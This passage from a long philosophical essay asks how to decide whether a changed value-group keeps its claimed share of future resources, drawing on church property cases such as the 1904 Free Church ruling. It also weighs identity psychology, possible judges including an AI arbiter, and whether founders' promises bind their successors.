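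The minority appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which decided for them by five to two in August 1904. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, said that a court should only find out what the founders had thought important, not judge for itself whether a doctrine was sound or important. He held that a church's identity consists in the unity of its doctrines, so the size of the majority made no difference. People could change their beliefs as their consciences required, but they had "no right to change the object endowed" by earlier donors. He took Chalmers's address as strong evidence of what those donors had paid for.

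Halsbury also doubted that the two churches had united in belief. As far as he could see, neither had given up its old opinions, and they had merely agreed not to discuss their differences. Lord Robertson, the only Scottish judge on the panel, added that the minority had "done nothing but remain where they were".

Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the Free Church had been incapable of growth from the start, "a dead branch and not a living Church". Because its founders had claimed to be the true Church of Scotland, free of the state, he thought it must at least be able to revise the statement of belief its ministers signed. He also mocked the majority for treating Chalmers's address like a company prospectus. Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, pointed out that the church's model trust deed mentioned possible unions with other Christian bodies. Lord Alverstone, in the majority, replied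 that the funds could not pass through a union to a body that rejected the church's fundamental principles.

The two sides disagreed less than the result suggests. The Churchman's column *The Month* observed soon after the judgment that Lindley also set limits to change, since he thought the church had to remain Christian, Protestant and reformed, and probably Presbyterian. All seven judges could therefore accept that a church might forfeit its property by abandoning something fundamental, and they disagreed about whether the Establishment Principle was fundamental. Macnaghten considered it a very small question. At least three of the five judges in the majority declined to rule finally on predestination, so the property changed hands because of the Establishment Principle alone, which concerned a connection with the state that the Free Church had not had for nearly sixty years.

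Chance may also have played a part. Six judges first heard the appeal, but Lord Shand died before they gave judgment, and a panel of seven heard it again. According to rumour, Shand's vote would have split the first panel three to three, which would have left the Scottish decision standing. Cranmer calls this pure speculation and thinks the Lords decided correctly. Chalmers's address made clear what the first Assembly believed.

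This was close to an ideal case for the doctrine rule. The founders had written down their beliefs at length and used them to raise money, and the judges had all the documents. Two of the seven judges still disagreed with the others about which beliefs mattered.

A third group, the Free Presbyterians, also thought it was the true Free Church. They had left in 1893 in protest against the act of 1892. In *The House of Lords' Decision and its Bearings on the F.P. Church* (1904), the Free Presbyterian Magazine argued that Halsbury's reasoning favoured them. If a church remains the same only while its doctrine does, the magazine reasoned, the Free Church had ceased to exist when it passed that act, and the minority who won in 1904 had spent eight years in a different church. The Free Presbyterians had not taken part in the lawsuit, so the Lords never considered their claim. If doctrine decides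 whether a party is the same, a group that has just won a share for keeping its doctrine can lose it to a stricter group that left earlier.

### Parliament steps in

The winners could not use what they had won. The Secretary for Scotland told the Lords that the judgment gave 27 ministers and 2,743 members between £1.5 million and £2 million, as well as land and buildings, according to Hansard (1905), the official record of parliamentary debates. The United Free Church had to leave its college in Edinburgh on 29 September 1904 (*New College in Exile*, University of Edinburgh).

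The minority's supporters disputed the numbers. According to Hansard, Lord Wemyss told the House of Lords that the minority had 170 to 180 organised congregations. The numbers were hard to settle partly because in the Highlands, where most of the minority lived, many people attended a church for years as "adherents" without becoming full members, and it was unclear whether to count them.

A royal commission reported in April 1905 that the Free Church could not carry out all the purposes for which it held the property. In August, Parliament passed the *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905*, which set up five commissioners to divide the property between the two churches in a "fair and equitable" way. No court could review their decisions. For each local church building, the commissioners counted the people who had belonged to the congregation on the day before the union, still lived in the district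 and now attended either church. If at least a third of them attended the Free Church, it got the building. The Free Church also received money to train ministers, support retired ones and run its affairs.

The counting date was also negotiated. The government's first draft counted people at the time of the inquiry. According to Hansard, the government then offered to use 1900 instead and suggested lowering the threshold from a third to a quarter in return. The final act used 1900 but kept the threshold at a third. By 1908 the Free Church had more than 100 churches, and the United Free Church had recovered the college, the Assembly Hall and all the foreign missions.

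Lord Robertson accepted that Parliament had to act but objected to the method. He would have taken from the Free Church only what it could not use for the purposes of the trusts. He thought that giving property to a larger body because it was larger would set a dangerous precedent. Wemyss imagined a future government telling a lord that he had more houses than he needed and could manage with a flat. The Free Church itself had offered to give up whatever it could not use if others first recognised its ownership.

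The outcome shows a risk of relying on the doctrine rule. If one small congregation kept B's original doctrine, a judge could award it 30 percent of the future's resources, but the rest of the world might not let it keep them, particularly if it could not use them. In Scotland, a legislature could divide the property peacefully. If nobody had similar authority over a division of the future, the stronger side might take what it wanted.

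Parliament also avoided saying what would happen if either church changed again. The United Free Church had declared that it could alter its constitution and standards of belief, and that it held its property on that basis. A member of the Commons asked whether the churches would keep their property after a change of doctrine. According to Hansard, the Lord Advocate, the government's chief Scottish law officer, replied that it would depend on the change and on what the church's constitution allowed. The Spectator had already advised churches to give themselves a written power to change their doctrines. It complained that the Lords' rule fined a church "for presuming to think", although it accepted that the decision was good law.

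### When neither side has left the faith

The Free Church divided again in January 2000, this time over discipline. A court had acquitted Donald Macleod, a professor at the church's college, of indecent assault, but his opponents kept protesting. The church suspended 22 ministers, who left and formed the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). They sued for all the church's property or, failing that, whatever part the court thought right. They claimed the right to keep protesting was fundamental to the Free Church, and that the majority had abandoned that right in 1995.

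Lady Paton, who decided the case in March 2005, examined doctrine only to identify the church's essential tenets and see whether either side had departed from them. In a case summary for *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases*, Cranmer reports that she did not consider continued protest a fundamental principle, and thought the majority had respected it anyway. The majority could therefore keep the property. She found that the breakaway group had not abandoned any fundamental tenet either, but declined to consider apportioning the property because some of the group appeared to have broken the church's rules of discipline.

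A doctrine test can't choose between two groups that both pass it. In this case, the result depended on discipline, which the majority controlled. The losers kept looking for a doctrinal difference. The Aquila Report's *Battle over Free Church of Scotland property may turn over hymn singing* describes their later argument that the majority had lost its legitimacy by allowing hymns. When a large share depends on whether a party is judged the same, small differences can become useful evidence.

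An English court dealt with a similar case by dividing the property. In 1967 followers of a Hindu sect set up a charity in London to promote the faith of Swaminarayan. The sect divided in 1985 over allegations of misconduct against its leader. Most members rejected the allegations and continued to regard him as divine, while a minority believed he had lost his office. The charity then owned temples worth £540,000 and a fund of about £26,600. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Varsani & Ors v Jesani & Ors* (1998), the trial judge thought that both groups still held the essential beliefs of 1967. The founders had not foreseen the split, and no civil court could reunite the two groups.

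The minority replied that the court should determine the faith's essential tenets and which group still held them. The Attorney-General, who represents the public interest in charities, agreed that the court had to settle the purpose of the gift first. He worried that people would give less if courts were too ready to change what gifts were for. But according to *Varsani and others v Jesani, Patel and Her Majesty's Attorney-General*, a summary of the case, the appeal judges allowed a division without deciding who was right about the faith. They relied on a statute that lets a court redirect a charitable gift when its original terms no longer provide a suitable way to use it. The court then has to respect "the spirit of the gift", which here meant its spirit when everyone still worshipped together.

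This approach would suit two branches of B that had developed differently from the same doctrine. But it could encourage artificial splits, unless the court divided the share in proportion to each branch's number of adherents.

### American courts and questions of doctrine

Courts in the United States have gone further in refusing to judge doctrine. In *Watson v. Jones* (1871), a Presbyterian congregation in Louisville, Kentucky, had divided over slavery. The national church's General Assembly recognised the antislavery group as the true congregation, and the Supreme Court accepted its decision. The Court rejected the English practice of asking who had kept the original doctrine. It held that when a congregation belongs to a larger church with its own courts, judges must follow the highest church court on questions of faith and discipline. Independent congregations could follow their own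 rules, such as majority voting.

That practice survived in some states. In 1966 two congregations in Savannah, Georgia, left the Presbyterian Church in the United States, complaining that it ordained women and made political statements. Georgia's courts treated local church property as held in trust for the national church only while the national church kept to its original doctrine. A jury found that it had not and awarded the buildings to the congregations. In the Hull Church case of 1969, named after one of the congregations, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision because the Constitution's protection of religious freedom did not allow a jury to decide what a church's doctrines meant or how important each one was. Georgia's highest court then abandoned the implied trust entirely, and the congregations kept their buildings.

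*Jones v. Wolf* (1979) offered an alternative. A congregation in Macon, Georgia, voted 164 to 94 to leave the same national church, and a church commission declared that the 94 were the true congregation. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a state could ignore such declarations and apply "neutral principles of law". Judges could read the deeds, the local church's charter, the state's statutes and the national church's constitution, as long as they did not have to interpret doctrine. A church that wanted its property to stay with the loyal group could say so in those documents before a dispute arose. The four dissenters objected that this approach could override a decision the church had already made through its own government.

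These methods would treat B's 30 points very differently. In the split described earlier, 80 percent of B's adherents moved to B1, 15 percent moved to the more radical B2, and 5 percent kept the original doctrine, B0. The results below are inferences from the cases.

| Method | What the judge has to find out | Likely result for B's 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 1904 | Whether B1 and B2 gave up a fundamental tenet | All to B0 if both did |
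| Churches Act, 1905 | What each branch can use, and how many belong to it | Most to B1, with enough for the others to continue |
| *Varsani*, 1998 | Whether the split has made the original terms unworkable | Divided among the branches |
| *Watson*, 1871 | Which branch B's highest council recognises | All to that branch, probably B1 |
| *Jones*, 1979 | What B's charter and the agreement provide | Whatever they specify |

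The American methods spare the judge from interpreting B's values by leaving that task to others. Under *Watson*, B's council interprets them, so the outcome depends on who controls the council. Under *Jones*, the drafters have to interpret them in advance, and if they haven't, a court may defer to the majority. Members of B0 could then lose everything even though no one disputed that they alone still held the original view.

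Sometimes no judge has authority over both sides. In October 2025 Gafcon, a movement of conservative Anglican churches, rejected the leadership of the Archbishop of Canterbury and announced that its members had not left the Anglican Communion but were the Anglican Communion. The Communion is a fellowship of self-governing churches, and it has no court that can settle that claim for all of them. A division of the future among independent powers could have the same problem.

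### How people judge sameness

Experiments on ordinary people suggest that a judge's own values will affect the verdict. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments on which mental changes make someone seem like a different person. Participants considered imaginary cases, such as a person who loses one mental capacity after an injury. Changes in moral traits mattered most. Changes in memory, especially personal memory, also mattered, while changes in perception made little difference.

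Their follow-up, *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), studied real changes by surveying 248 people who had a family member with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often changes a person's moral behaviour, Alzheimer's mainly damages memory, and ALS mainly affects movement. Relatives reported the greatest loss of identity with frontotemporal dementia and the least with ALS. Moral change was the main predictor of whether the patient still seemed like the same person, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

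This is awkward for a party whose purpose is moral. A change in its values is the kind of change most likely to make people say it has become something else, even if its members, institutions and memories are intact.

The direction of the change also matters. Kevin Tobia, in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), used a story based on a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. Some participants read that he had been kind and became cruel, and others read the reverse. People were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man when he became cruel than when he became kind.

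Julian De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues found a similar pattern for groups in *Normative Judgments and Individual Essence* (2017). Participants considered a nation that became either more egalitarian or more discriminatory, and were more likely to say it was still the same nation if it had improved. The effect depended on what each participant counted as an improvement. The researchers traced it to a belief that things are good deep down, so that a change for the better brings out what was already there, while a change for the worse hides or destroys it.

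If people judge parties in the same way, rivals will tend to see a change they dislike as a loss of identity. Suppose B's members came to accept the creation of artificial minds, which A welcomes and C abhors. A's members might sincerely say that B had finally understood its own principles, while C's might just as sincerely say that B no longer existed. Newman's notes might not prevent this, since a judge who liked the result could more easily find early signs of it.

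The experiments are limited as evidence about property. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that people who say someone is "not the same person" may only mean that he is very unlike his former self. A woman might say this of her husband after he developed dementia, but she would not conclude that his house had lost its owner. Participants also had nothing to gain from their answers, and the bias would probably be worse in a rival who stood to gain a lot when judging a claim to a share.

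### Comparing the judges

**The party itself** knows its own view best. B's members can tell whether a new principle grew out of old arguments or came from outside, and they will accept their own verdict more readily than a stranger's. But a party can almost always rule that it is still the same. The Free Church's act of 1892 let the church decide which beliefs belonged to the substance of its faith, so the people who wanted a change could also rule that it was harmless. The majority can even remove dissenters before asking the members whether the party is the same.

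Two signs of failure would be that a party had approved every change it ever considered and that it had repeatedly expelled members shortly before a vote. A secret ballot that included the expelled members would show whether the leaders spoke for the party, but not whether the party had stayed the same.

**Rivals** have the opposite interest. If B lost its share and the others divided it in proportion to their own, A would gain about 21 points and C about 9. Hardly anyone could judge B's claim fairly with that much to gain. The drafters could remove much of the temptation by sending a forfeited share to someone other than the judges. The sincere bias that De Freitas and his colleagues found would remain, and rivals might still want to keep resources from a view they hated.

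Rivals have some advantages as judges. They have no reason to overlook a takeover of B, and a verdict they accept is more likely to last, as Russia's succession to the Soviet Union's UN seat suggests. They would show bias if they excused changes in their own history that they condemned in B's. The parties could check for this by having them judge accounts of several changes, including their own party's, with the names removed.

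**A court** can be independent of both sides, hear evidence and give reasons, but independent judges often know less about the subject of the dispute. After the 1904 ruling, critics complained that English judges could not understand Scottish church affairs. The Free Presbyterian Church of Scotland replied that the judges were highly capable, had full information from both sides and included a Scot. That seems a fair answer for a case about documents. It would be less convincing if the judges had to decide whether a value that no ordinary human could understand had developed legitimately from one that humans could understand.

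Courts can also follow the law to a result that nobody will accept, as the Lords did. That failure was clear within months, when Parliament had to intervene. Other failures are harder to see. If judges who shared B1's values usually found for B1, or if similar cases turned out differently before different panels, the reasons given in the judgments would not be the real reasons for the decisions. A single case can't reveal this, and a division might produce only a few such cases in a million years, too few to show a pattern.

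**An agreed text** has no interests, and the parties can read it before they sign. It fails when the drafters didn't foresee the dispute. The UK Supreme Court's *Shergill v Khaira* (2014) concerned a Sikh temple in Birmingham whose trust deed gave power over the trustees to a particular holy man "or his successor". He died in 2001, and his immediate successor died a few months later. A third man then claimed the office and tried to replace the trustees. The trustees argued that "successor" meant only the second man, and that the third was not a true successor anyway. A note at the end of the temples' 1991 constitution had named the second man as successor, but a 2003 revision named someone else.

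The lower appeal court had halted the whole case because it thought the succession was a religious question. The Supreme Court found this very hard to justify. There were ordinary legal questions to decide, such as whether the trustees could validly sign such a deed and what its words meant, and the answers might have ended the dispute before anyone reached the religious questions. A judge deciding whether a party is still the same could likewise start with the ordinary legal questions and leave sameness until last.

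Even a detailed text needs someone to apply it. The Swaminarayan sect's constitution set out how to handle a leader's misconduct and gave a committee a role in the process. The committee cleared the leader in March 1985, but the minority denied that the decision was valid. A text has failed when both sides quote the same clause in their favour. Drafters could test for this problem before signing by giving the draft and a set of imaginary splits to people who had not helped write it. If those readers disagreed about who got the share, the clause would need more work.

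**An AI arbiter** might combine a court's independence with far more knowledge. Forethought proposes one for wagers about open moral questions. The parties choose a model, possibly a future one, from a developer they both roughly trust, and agree on the question's wording, the date for asking it, and tests of the model's fairness, openness and rigour. The model reviews what people have learned by then, does its own reasoning, and decides for one side or cancels the deal. Forethought thinks an AI judge could have advantages over a human one because it has no personal ties to the parties, its biases may be easier to inspect, and it may have a record of answering many similar questions fairly.

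Forethought admits that choosing the model and the prompt would itself require negotiation. That choice could decide a claim about identity. The arbiter could reasonably be asked "Do B1's adherents hold the principles listed in the agreement?" or "Is B1 what B's founders would have come to believe?", and the answer might be yes to one and no to the other. The parties, not the arbiter, would have to choose between these questions, which amounts to choosing between the doctrine rule and a version of the descent rule.

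The model could also be biased in ways its tests miss. Its developer might belong to one of the parties, or its training might have given it values close to A's. If it judged people the way the participants in the experiments did, it would call the changes it favoured developments and the others corruptions. The parties could check for this bias by asking about the same change with the names swapped, the direction reversed, or the wording changed. If the verdict changed, it would not deserve much trust. They could also ask the model about old disputes, such as the Free Church case, but that case has no agreed answer, so the test would mainly show which side the model tended to favour.

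Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 20 percent chance of giving the wrong verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. If they learned from the same material and always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 20 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

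An arbiter chosen at the signing might be too limited to understand what B becomes. A later model might understand B's successors but have learned its values in a world that one party dominated. The losing side would then have much the same complaint as someone judged by a rival. If the later model also reasoned in ways no human could follow, people might be unable to tell a wise verdict from a corrupt one, as with Carlsmith's galaxy-sized version of himself.

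Cancelling the deal is also less useful here than in Forethought's wagers. Ava and Ben can keep their money if a model can't determine whether moral facts exist, but somebody must control the 30 points while it remains unclear whether B1 or B2 is still B. Parfit's example of the club suggests that this question could stay open forever, because there may be no further fact for even a perfect judge to discover. Leaving the points with whoever already has them favours the branch that seized the institutions first, while freezing them denies them to both branches and gives outsiders a reason to prolong the dispute. Dividing them by a fixed formula avoids both problems, but gives any group that can make its claim hard to judge a chance of getting some of the points.

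## Whether present views may bind their successors

Suppose an arbiter rules that the adherents of B*, the view that developed out of B, are B's successors. They receive B's 30 points and inherit B's promise to leave the other 70 to A and C. None of them signed the agreement. After long reflection, they think A and C are wasting most of the universe, and they would not accept these terms today. They ask why they should keep a promise that other people made for the sake of values they have given up.

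### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

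Most people believe that someone who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. The wording of the promise can't prevent this, just as a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order can still call off the attack. Addiction is an exception because it clouds judgement. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't release the friend by begging for one. But the Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit concludes that the Russian's wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to somebody else. She may believe that the young man she married is gone and that her husband is only his later self. In that case nobody can release her, just as nobody can release someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

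Parfit thinks a change of self affects the maker and the recipient of a promise differently. A woman can promise to help "you, and all of your later selves", and no later change in the recipient will undermine her promise. But if she promises that she and all her later selves will help, a later self could object that the earlier one had no power to commit anyone else. Parfit finds it plausible that the later self's obligation weakens as her psychological connections to the self who made the promise weaken. He doesn't think this strictly follows, since later selves might inherit commitments, as some people believe children do from their parents.

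Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this difference to argue against Parfit. If one self can't commit another, the young man had no right to sign away land that only his later self would inherit. Beck also points out that the wife will have changed over twenty years. If she has changed as much as her husband, her younger self's promise no longer binds her, and she is free to revoke the document. Finally, the husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, projects and character traits. His wife made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep some power to release her. Beck thinks no one can say whether that power cancels what remains of her obligation.

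Beck's objection about the inheritance applies directly to a division of the future, because the founders would be assigning galaxies that only their successors could reach. B*'s members could say that the founders had no right to give those galaxies to A and C, but their own 30 points come from the same agreement. If the founders had no power to assign distant galaxies, B*'s members have no better claim to any of them than anyone else does.

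They also can't tell the arbiter they are B to collect the share, and then tell A they are somebody else to escape the terms. Parfit imagines a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. Other people could more plausibly reply that it was him.

The Russian made his commitment to himself and appointed his wife to guard it. He made no promise to the peasants, and they gave him nothing. B's founders would do much the same if they told trustees never to let anyone change how B's own share is used. Their promise to leave A's and C's shares alone is different, because other people accepted it and gave something up for it.

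### What successors owe their own founders

A resolution about one's own conduct usually lasts only as long as the person wants it to. The Prindle Institute's *Bill Gates and the Ethics of Personal Pledges* gives the example of someone who pledges to get up at six, is still awake at midnight, and drops the pledge without asking anyone. On this model, B's successors could abandon the founders' plans for the share whenever they liked. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide what to do partly because of what he wanted ten years ago.

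Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that it can be reasonable for present views to bind later ones. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves whose values differ. The present self decides for the whole collective until, as he puts it in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), it steps down and hands that power to the next self. The present self evaluates an outcome by taking a weighted average of the values all the selves place on it. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people largely free to choose the weights, but that a past self can sometimes deserve some weight.

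In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and stayed at home to practise and study while her friends went out. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. Roshni can reasonably count her grandmother's wish as a reason to go. Pettigrew thinks Blandine can likewise count the wishes of the past selves whose work won her the university place.

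He also defends what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, under which anyone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by her past selves must give those selves' preferences some weight. The obligation is stronger when the sacrifice was greater, and weaker when she had no chance to refuse the benefit.

Giving the founders' views some weight is much less than giving them a veto. Suppose that B's founders rate their old project at 10 and a new one at 0, while their successors rate the old project at 4 and the new one at 6. If the founders' ratings have weight w and the successors' have weight 1 − w, the old project scores 4 + 6w and the new one scores 6 − 6w, so the old project wins if w is more than a sixth. But if the successors rate the old project at 0 and the new one at 10, the founders would need more than half the weight. A modest weight can therefore decide a close question,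 but it won't keep successors working on a project they strongly oppose.

Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind on the grounds that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that people can have obligations that no one may enforce. He adds that Nozick himself lets people claim unowned land, which imposes duties on others who never agreed to them. The second reply is relevant here because a division of the future would consist mostly of claims to unowned matter.

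Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice limits what the founders can ask of their successors. To rule out favours done to put others in debt, he excludes any action whose purpose, if achieved, would compensate the person who performed it. If Roshni's grandmother taught her so that Roshni would go to university, the teaching was an investment and Roshni owes nothing for it. It was a sacrifice if her grandmother wanted to let her go if she wished. Founders who gave things up so that their doctrine would govern a galaxy therefore seem to have been investing. On this account, their wishes would have a claim on their successors only if they had meant to leave those successors free to choose.

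Dale Dorsey (2017), in *Prudence and past selves*, argues that people can benefit their past selves as well as their future ones. He appeals to a kind of reciprocity, in which someone who expects her future self to cooperate with her present projects should cooperate with her past self's projects. In *What We Owe the Past*, a forum writer named Austin applies a similar idea to his own life. At 17 he was confirmed as a Catholic, which committed him to attending Mass every Sunday. At 27 his feelings about the church are more complicated, but he still goes almost every week, partly because he wants his 37-year-old self to honour what he values now.

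B*'s members will presumably want their successors to continue their work. This gives them a reason to respect the founders' work, because a practice of respecting the past might make later people more likely to continue it. Setting that example is perhaps the only reason it gives them. Unlike the parties to an ordinary bargain, the founders are gone and can't stop cooperating if B* ignores them, and the next generation can ignore B* however faithfully its members honoured B.

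Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, thinks Dorsey faces a dilemma. If a person's selves are like separate people, reciprocity might give them moral duties to one another, but it wouldn't make honouring the past a matter of self-interest. If they are parts of one agent whose life extends over time, she already has reason to care about her whole life and needs no bargain between selves.

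Kauppinen prefers the second view, because later choices can change what earlier efforts amounted to. He imagines Kathy, a biologist who has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's genetically modified cattle feed. The company now offers her a splendid laboratory, but if she accepts, it will soon reverse everything she achieved. Kauppinen thinks her past gives her a reason of her own to refuse, in addition to any concern for the cattle. This differs from the sunk cost fallacy, such as going to a concert only because the ticket was expensive, since nothing done later can make the ticket a better or worse investment. B*'s members might have a similar reason not to wreck what the founders built, but only if they regard the founders' history as their own.

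In 2009 the philosopher Ben Bradley objected to the assumption behind this argument, that how good something is in itself for a person can depend on its relations to other things. If he is right, Kathy's choice of job cannot change how good her nine years were for her. The objection also seems to count against Dorsey, at least where the supposed benefit to a past self consists in someone later finishing its projects.

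Founders may not want this kind of loyalty anyway. A commenter on Austin's post recalled his grandfather telling him to live his own life and not feel obliged to visit. B's founders could likewise release their successors from their plans for B's share, but not from any promises the founders had made to A or C.

### What successors owe the other parties

Suppose C's founders gave up everything near Earth in return for B's promise to stay out of C's distant galaxies. If B*'s members later decide that the promise was foolish, that doesn't return what C gave up, and only C's people can release them from the promise.

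In Ord's example, a vegetarian and a charitable donor can end their bargain at any time because neither has done their part far in advance. A division of the future would be of little use if the parties could end it so easily. In Forethought's example of two superpowers, whichever pulled far ahead would nearly always wish it had made no agreement. If that wish were enough to release it, the agreement would stop protecting the weaker side once the other pulled far ahead.

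Someone who receives a promise sometimes has a duty to release the person who made it. Dori Kimel, a legal philosopher, argues that friends and others in close relationships should often release each other from promises that have become very burdensome. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, replies that this argument applies much better to changes in the world than to changes in the person who promised. If a friend has promised to help you move house and then breaks her leg, you should release her. You have much less reason to release her if she has merely stopped liking you. By the same reasoning, C might have to release B*'s members if keeping the promise would destroy them, but not because they have come to find C's values silly.

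B*'s members could appeal to Parfit and say that they have little psychological connection to the people who promised. C's best answer is that the duty comes with the share. If a man inherits a farm and his mother had sold a neighbour the right to use a path across it, he can't close the path, however little he resembles her. He could refuse the farm, but if he accepts it, he has to let the neighbour use the path.

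C's people may have changed too. If only C's original founders could release B, as only the young Russian could release his wife, the agreement might remain binding after everyone who could end it was gone. The parties could prevent this by making their promises to one another "and to their successors", much as Parfit suggests for individuals. C's successors could then release B from what it owed them, but not from what it owed A.

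### Jefferson, Madison and the dead

Thomas Jefferson considered the same problem for nations in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but must not use it up. He argued that if a man could burden his land with debts that outlasted him, he could consume in one lifetime what the land would produce for several generations. He concluded that, by the law of nature, generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

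Jefferson then calculated how long a majority could commit a nation. According to mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon, half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law or a debt are dead. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that no nation can rightly borrow more than it can repay in that time. He argued that a power to repeal laws would not work as well, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from using it.

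Madison replied in February 1790 that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives it to them only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe it to the dead to carry out the wishes that came with them. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, benefit later generations as well as the one that borrows, and others, such as the debt the United States then had, are mainly for their benefit. Madison thought fairness required only that the burdens the dead pass on not exceed the benefits.

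He also feared that when the laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, and people would fight violently over who owned what. He therefore relied on tacit consent, which he thought one could infer whenever people did not openly reject a law. Without it, he pointed out, everyone who came of age would have to agree expressly even to majority rule.

Jefferson's 19-year limit would need recalculating for a division of the future. If the signatories lived for a million years, the agreement would not expire in that time, because most of them would still be alive. If a change of values counted as a kind of death, it would expire once most of them had given up the values they held when they signed. That might happen within weeks if AI did most of the reflecting, or take many human lifetimes if Torges is right about how slowly people come to value new things.

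Madison's argument also applies only in part. A galaxy that nobody has visited is in its natural state, so B*'s members owe the dead nothing for improving it. But they may owe the dead a great deal for peace, because an agreement that prevented a war over the future would be much like a debt taken on to repel a conquest.

The burdens and benefits would be hard to compare, since B*'s members would measure both by their new values. In Nardo's model, a party that kept everything near Earth and later adopted its rival's values would consider its share almost worthless. If the founders had an even chance of winning everything, its members could say that a fight would have left them better off. The other side could reply that a war might have destroyed much of what they were fighting over, and that the founders made a good bargain by the values they held at the time. Madison was thinking of debts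 that both generations could count in dollars, but two views of what the universe is for may have no common unit.

### When the successor is the better judge

The young Russian thought of his later self as corrupt. Founders who choose to reflect usually expect to improve, since they hope to learn something. If one of B's founders could foresee that her successors would reject her doctrine after a thousand years of honest inquiry, she should treat this as evidence that the doctrine was wrong. If she wants B's share to do as much good as possible, she has good reason to let those successors decide how to use it.

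Pettigrew describes a related idea, though he doesn't accept it. If people's values are estimates of what is objectively good, they can usually ignore their old estimates, because their present ones already reflect any wisdom in the old ones. B*'s members would then not need to give B's doctrine separate weight. But this assumes that they remembered and considered what the founders knew. If a rival manipulated them, or if they forgot the founders' arguments, their later judgement may be no better than the founders'.

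Even excellent judgement gives B*'s members no right to anyone else's share. B's founders deferred to B*, their own successors, but A's founders did not, and they may have had equal confidence in successors of their own. If better judgement were enough to earn resources, each party's successors could claim all 100 points by the same reasoning. B*'s members would have no right to A's share even if a neutral test showed they were wiser, just as a violinist who becomes better than her rival doesn't come to own his violin. If A's people came to trust B*'s judgement, they could hand over their galaxies voluntarily.

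Some uses of a rival's share are much harder to tolerate. Suppose A's members fill their galaxies with wild ecosystems, as Tomasik's deep ecologists might. B's founders didn't mind, but B*'s members have come to believe that the animals' suffering is the worst thing in the universe. American abolitionists were in a similar position. The Constitution of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and in 1854 William Lloyd Garrison burned a copy in public and called it "a covenant with death". He thought no earlier bargain between the states could justify what it did to people who had never agreed to it.

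Garrison's reasoning seems right, and it shows what kind of horror can override a promise. If someone promises never to interfere in a neighbour's house and then hears him torturing a child, she should break the promise, because the child has a claim to her help that she and the neighbour could not bargain away. If the animals in A's galaxies suffer, they have a similar claim. It would be different if A's members turned their galaxies into machinery that felt nothing and that B*'s members considered worthless. B*'s members could object only that the resources might have done more good elsewhere, but when B's founders agreed to leave A's share alone, they knew their group might come to think that.

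The exception is still dangerous. A's members may sincerely deny that simple animals suffer, or may think it monstrous that B*'s members refuse to create billions of happy people. If sincere horror were enough to end the agreement, the agreement would fail when the parties disagreed most deeply, which is when they need it. Somebody other than B*'s members should therefore decide whether there are victims. Even if there are, B*'s members could claim at most a right to stop the harm. A would still own its galaxies and could use them for something else, so nobody could profit by declaring a rival's plans monstrous. B*'s members might also avoid the conflict by offering A some of their own 30 points in return for reducing the suffering.

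### When the founders were mistaken about their own values

Reflection sometimes shows people that they never wanted what they thought they wanted. Another reader of *What We Owe the Past* imagines Alex, who vows at 20 to give money every month for play pumps, merry-go-rounds that pump water. At 30 he learns that they do more harm than good. He had wanted all along to improve the world, so he serves his original purpose better by breaking the vow.

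B*'s members can correct that sort of mistake, or a mistake about the purpose itself, in their plans for their own share. A promise to another party is different. Suppose B's founders gave up the distant galaxies because they thought they wanted only comfortable lives near Earth. After reflection, their successors conclude that the founders had really cared about creating as many happy lives as possible and had never thought it through. C's founders accepted B's offer in good faith and gave up everything nearby. If one side has to lose out because of the mistake, it should be B's, which made it. C would have a much weaker case if its founders had noticed the mistake and encouraged it.

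There is also a practical reason not to treat mistakes as grounds for release. If a party could cancel the agreement by discovering a value it already held, but not by acquiring a new one, every party that wanted to escape would claim a discovery, and a judge could rarely prove otherwise.

### The case against binding

Bagchi thinks that most theories of promising overlook how much people give up when they bind themselves. People begin with limited knowledge and conflicting commitments, so they ought to keep revising their ends. Someone who never did so would only be living by values that a former self had chosen for her. A promise binds a person to act on her earlier values even after she has come to see things differently for good reasons.

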